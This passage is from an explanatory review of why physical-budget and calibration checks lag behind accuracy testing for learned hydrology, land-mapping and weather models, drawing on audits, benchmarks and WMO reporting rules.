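The extra term can also hide other mistakes. The team built a version of each network that tracks water on a map grid, and compared its stores and losses with independent data. Both versions removed water in winter, with losses through the loss cell peaking around February, although real snow kept building up until about April. The losses should have resembled evaporation, which is high in summer, but they were close to zero then. The relaxed version added water in spring, apparently replacing the snow it had removed with water from a source that didn't exist, yet its NSE at the basin outlet was 0.81.

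Strict closure is easier to justify in a model of the whole Earth than in a model of one catchment. Frame and colleagues point out that small unexplained losses in each catchment could eventually drain the global water cycle in a long simulation. A global model also has no neighbouring valley from which missing water could come. Its global scope may partly explain why Sha and colleagues found that closing global budgets was associated with better weather forecasts, since their network did not have to fit a separate rainfall record.

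High accuracy on a single river is weak evidence that a model conserves water. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two conceptual models to the same artificial flow record. One conserved water and had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.97. The other lost 15% of its water to a sink that was not included in its outputs, and had an NSE of 0.93.

They also ran 37 physical tests on 32 river and land-surface models. AI-based models passed 74% of the tests that applied to them and process-based models passed 76%. This is weak evidence that the two types are equally sound, because the models were not all run on the same tests. Five of the seven AI-based models were also versions of one design, the mass-conserving perceptron. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026) describes it as a store with gates for inflow, outflow and losses.

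Most of the failures came from wrong responses to changed inputs or from stores outside their physical range, not from budgets that failed to close over the long term. Enforcing mass balance would not necessarily fix either problem. A 15% leak could even go into an MC-LSTM's loss cell while the model's budget closed exactly, and only an independent estimate of evaporation would reveal it.

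## Why these checks lag behind accuracy testing

HydroTuring's leaking river model gets a respectable accuracy score, so a developer who tested only accuracy would not notice the missing water. Many developers still test little else, though this varies by field. Land mappers seldom test calibration, while weather forecasters test it routinely but have only recently begun to compare models on physical consistency.

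### Calibration in land mapping

For *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) collected 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 on pretrained networks for satellite images. The developers call their network a foundation model in 46% of these papers, and most of the others describe similar, earlier networks. Lehmann and colleagues then searched the same papers for tests of calibration. They found no expected calibration error (ECE), no Brier score and no reliability diagram, which plots stated probabilities against observed frequencies. The word "calibration" nearly always referred to sensors. The uncertainty section in the paper on AlphaEarth, a Google model, covers the uncertainty of the model's test scores, not of its individual predictions.

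The benchmarks have the same gap. GEO-Bench and PANGAEA, two collections of mapping tasks that developers use to compare encoders, test neither calibration nor predictive uncertainty. The robustness benchmarks REOBench and EarthShift measure only accuracy.

Most of these papers introduce an encoder, but the probabilities on a finished map also depend on the head, so any single calibration figure calls for caution. Developers report accuracy even though it also depends on the head.

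Studies of satellite-based climate variables do somewhat better. Gou and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates for learned models have "yet to be thoroughly adopted" in this field. Their survey gives one example of a learned model for each of 53 variables, and 14 of these examples include an uncertainty estimate. Those 14 include 7 of the 18 ocean examples but none of the 8 for the biosphere, which covers variables including biomass, land cover and fire. Because the examples were hand-picked, one per variable, these counts don't measure how common uncertainty estimates are in the field. The estimates can also be wrong, and Singh and colleagues found that mapmakers rarely check theirs.

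### Budgets and balances in weather forecasting

Weather services have run physics-based ensembles since the early 1990s, so they had scores for spread and probability long before learned models arrived. Developers of learned models adopted these scores. WeatherBench 2, a standard benchmark for such models, includes both the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and spread.

Physical checks have no such tradition. Kasteleyn and colleagues compared six earlier benchmarks for learned weather models and found that none tested mass and energy budgets or the balance between wind and pressure. Only one, ChaosBench, tested how much energy a forecast has at each scale. Individual teams run physical checks, but they tend to choose measures that suit their own model's aims, which makes the results hard to compare. Kasteleyn's framework addresses this but leaves out CRPS and ordinary error, so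 a developer who also wants those measures needs at least one more tool.

A larger effort began in late 2024 under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency. In *WP-MIP*, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) describe an archive that by July 2026 held 42 sets of ten-day forecasts for 2024 from physics-based, learned and hybrid models. They explain that learned models need new checks because forecasters have generally, and "perhaps unjustifiably", taken some qualities of physics-based forecasts for granted.

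### What forecasters and mapmakers have to report

The WMO (2023) manual sets rules for centres that supply global forecasts to other countries. Centres that run ensembles must submit scores for the ensemble mean, the spread and the CRPS every month. The manual also recommends tables that compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies for events such as 25 mm of rain in a day. The rules go further for seasonal forecasts, where a centre that wants recognition as a global producer must supply reliability diagrams based on forecasts for at least 15 past years. Centres must report any failure to meet the minimum requirements, and WMO can then reconsider their status. WMO still listed the manual among its guides in October 2026.

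The required ensemble scores include no check of budgets or balances. Centres calculate the scores for wind, temperature and pressure on a 1.5° grid, which is about 167 km at the equator and cannot represent waves shorter than about 330 km. A forecast could therefore lose all detail below that scale without changing its scores. Each centre also compares its forecasts with its own analysis, so an error shared by both can go unnoticed. The newer WMO archive reduces this problem by offering analyses from five centres.

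For land maps, the rules that Sialelli and colleagues describe concern totals and map accuracy, not the probabilities of individual pixels. Countries that report changes in forest carbon under the United Nations' REDD+ scheme or the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change must include an uncertainty. Space agencies grade the validation of satellite products through their joint committee, CEOS. Stage 4, the highest grade that land-cover maps have reached, involves repeated validation as mapmakers update a product. Such checks of global land cover can use more than 21,000 sampled blocks of land. The checks can show how often the labels are right, but a map could do well on them and still have badly calibrated probabilities.

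### Rankings that reward accuracy

One proposed cause of the lag is that developers work towards whatever the rankings measure. In the WMO archive, a ranking based only on temperature error beyond day seven would favour the learned model with the least realistic winds. That model, from the China Meteorological Administration, had the lowest temperature error of the learned models at the 500 hPa level by smoothing away features it could not predict. By day ten, its winds had too little energy even in waves 8,000 km long. The German weather service's learned model kept more energy than the others over a broad range of scales, but its errors grew faster.

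In the archive's hybrid models, a physics-based model follows the large-scale pattern of a learned forecast and fills in the detail. These forecasts were also more realistic but less accurate. Their temperature errors were 0.1 to 0.2 K larger than those of the learned forecasts, apparently because of the extra detail.

But rankings cannot be the whole explanation, because land mapping hardly has a shared ranking, and even its accuracy tests are inconsistent. Corley and colleagues counted 401 benchmarks, and 35% of the papers with usable benchmark data included none of the ten most popular. They also compared scores that several papers gave for the same model on the same benchmark, using the same general method. The scores usually agreed closely, but in 47 of 252 cases they differed by at least 5 percentage points. For the encoder CROMA, published scores on a map of cashew plantations were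 30.1% and 62.2%, possibly because the teams used different decoders.

The lack of a shared testing program may do more harm than the focus on accuracy. Developers of language models have such programs, and if land mappers had one, its maintainers could add a calibration score for every model at once. Corley and colleagues propose a shared program for satellite models, but none of their six recommendations calls for calibration tests, and the one on uncertainty concerns how much a test score varies between repeated runs. Lehmann, who worked on both audits, and his co-authors do recommend a calibration measure alongside accuracy.

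### Missing truth and faulty references

The lack of ground truth, which Gou and colleagues name as a major barrier to checking uncertainty, does little to justify the complete absence of calibration scores in the 152 papers. Weather forecasters test their probabilities even though they cannot observe the true chance of rain. For a network that predicts classes, calculating an ECE takes only the probabilities the network already produces and the test labels developers already use to measure accuracy.

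Detailed tests are lacking partly because labels are scarce. A thousand labels give a fairly precise figure for overall accuracy. But dividing them among ten biomes, with ten probability bins each, leaves an average of ten labels per bin, too few to assess calibration well in any one biome. In regions with no labels, mapmakers cannot verify the accuracy or the uncertainty estimates.

Physical checks face a different problem because ERA5's own budgets do not quite close. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues add that closing the energy budget is difficult even for established physics-based models. A developer might reasonably hesitate to publish a budget residual that comes partly from the training data. But checks for dry-air drift and negative rainfall do not depend on ERA5, and developers still score wind forecasts against ERA5 even though it understates the strongest winds.

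### Outputs that nobody saved

Some checks are impossible because many archived weather forecasts lack evaporation, precipitation or surface pressure. The organizers of the WMO archive asked for accumulated flows of heat and radiation so that other researchers could calculate energy budgets, but they accept learned models that provide only some of the requested variables.

In land mapping, developers often don't release their trained networks. For 39% of the papers in the audit, they released no trained weights, so nobody else can run the model and measure its calibration. Published maps can also lack useful probabilities. The WorldCereal cropland map includes a confidence layer based on the probability of the winning class, but its makers warn that it "does not reflect actual accuracy". The ECHOSAT canopy-height map has no uncertainty layer.

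However, missing outputs are partly a result of the lag. Developers decide what a network predicts and which outputs to save, and a team that planned to check a budget would save the flows. Sha and colleagues trained FuXi to predict every flow that its water and energy corrections needed. Checks on energy spectra and geostrophic balance need only wind and the height of pressure surfaces, which are standard outputs of global models. Yet five of the six earlier weather benchmarks included neither check.

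### Computing costs and users' demands

One global canopy-height map that Sialelli and colleagues cite required running an ensemble of ten networks over the entire area. The WMO archive omits ensembles because the extra data would have meant using a coarser grid.

Storing probabilities is also a burden. The world's land surface contains about 1.5 trillion 10 m by 10 m pixels. At one byte per value, before compression, a map of the most likely class takes 1.5 terabytes, and a map of the probabilities of ten classes takes 15 terabytes. Mapmakers can save space by keeping only the highest probability for each pixel, but users then lose information they need to estimate the area of each class.

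These resource demands are a good explanation for maps without uncertainty layers but a weak one for the missing tests, because a developer can measure calibration on a few thousand test images without mapping the world. Learned models have also greatly reduced the computation needed for weather ensembles. ECMWF put the second version of its learned ensemble, AIFS-ENS, into operation on 12 May 2026.

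The last proposed cause is weak demand. Sialelli and colleagues suggest that many users may lack the statistical training to use an uncertainty layer correctly. This is plausible, but it is the judgement of mapmakers and was not drawn from a user survey. Some users do need uncertainty estimates, including countries that report forest carbon. But they need the error of a national total, which they can estimate from a random sample of field plots without using pixel probabilities. Their demand therefore gives a network's developer little reason to calibrate it.

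### What the contrast with weather suggests

Weather forecasters face several of the same obstacles as mapmakers. They cannot observe true uncertainty, their reference data contain errors, and their physics-based ensembles require a lot of computation. They test calibration anyway, so these obstacles probably explain little of the difference between the two fields.

Two other differences seem more important. Unlike mapmakers, forecasters cheaply get new outcomes every day to check their predictions against. Forecasting centres must also calculate the same scores in the same way and submit them to a common body, and developers of land-mapping networks have no equivalent.

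Weather forecasting has plentiful data and well-understood physical laws, but comparisons between models still largely left out checks of physical budgets and balances. Plentiful data are evidently not enough if nobody has made a check part of the standard set. Forecasters also had less reason to add these checks while all their models solved physical equations, even though some of those models also fail to conserve quantities such as mass or energy.

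This comparison cannot prove that common rules cause better testing. WMO may have been able to require CRPS only because many centres already ran ensembles and had the data to calculate it. Formal rules are also not always necessary. Lehmann and colleagues point out that calibration tests are standard in language-model research, where no intergovernmental body requires them. Shared testing programs may have helped, since one of them, HELM, scores models on several measures at once.

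The WMO archive could provide better evidence about why these checks lag. Its organizers plan to develop physical checks that work for all types of model and to use the results in guidance for national weather services. If checks of budgets and spectra become routine after that guidance appears, while ERA5 still has its faults, the lack of a standard was probably a bigger obstacle than the imperfect data.
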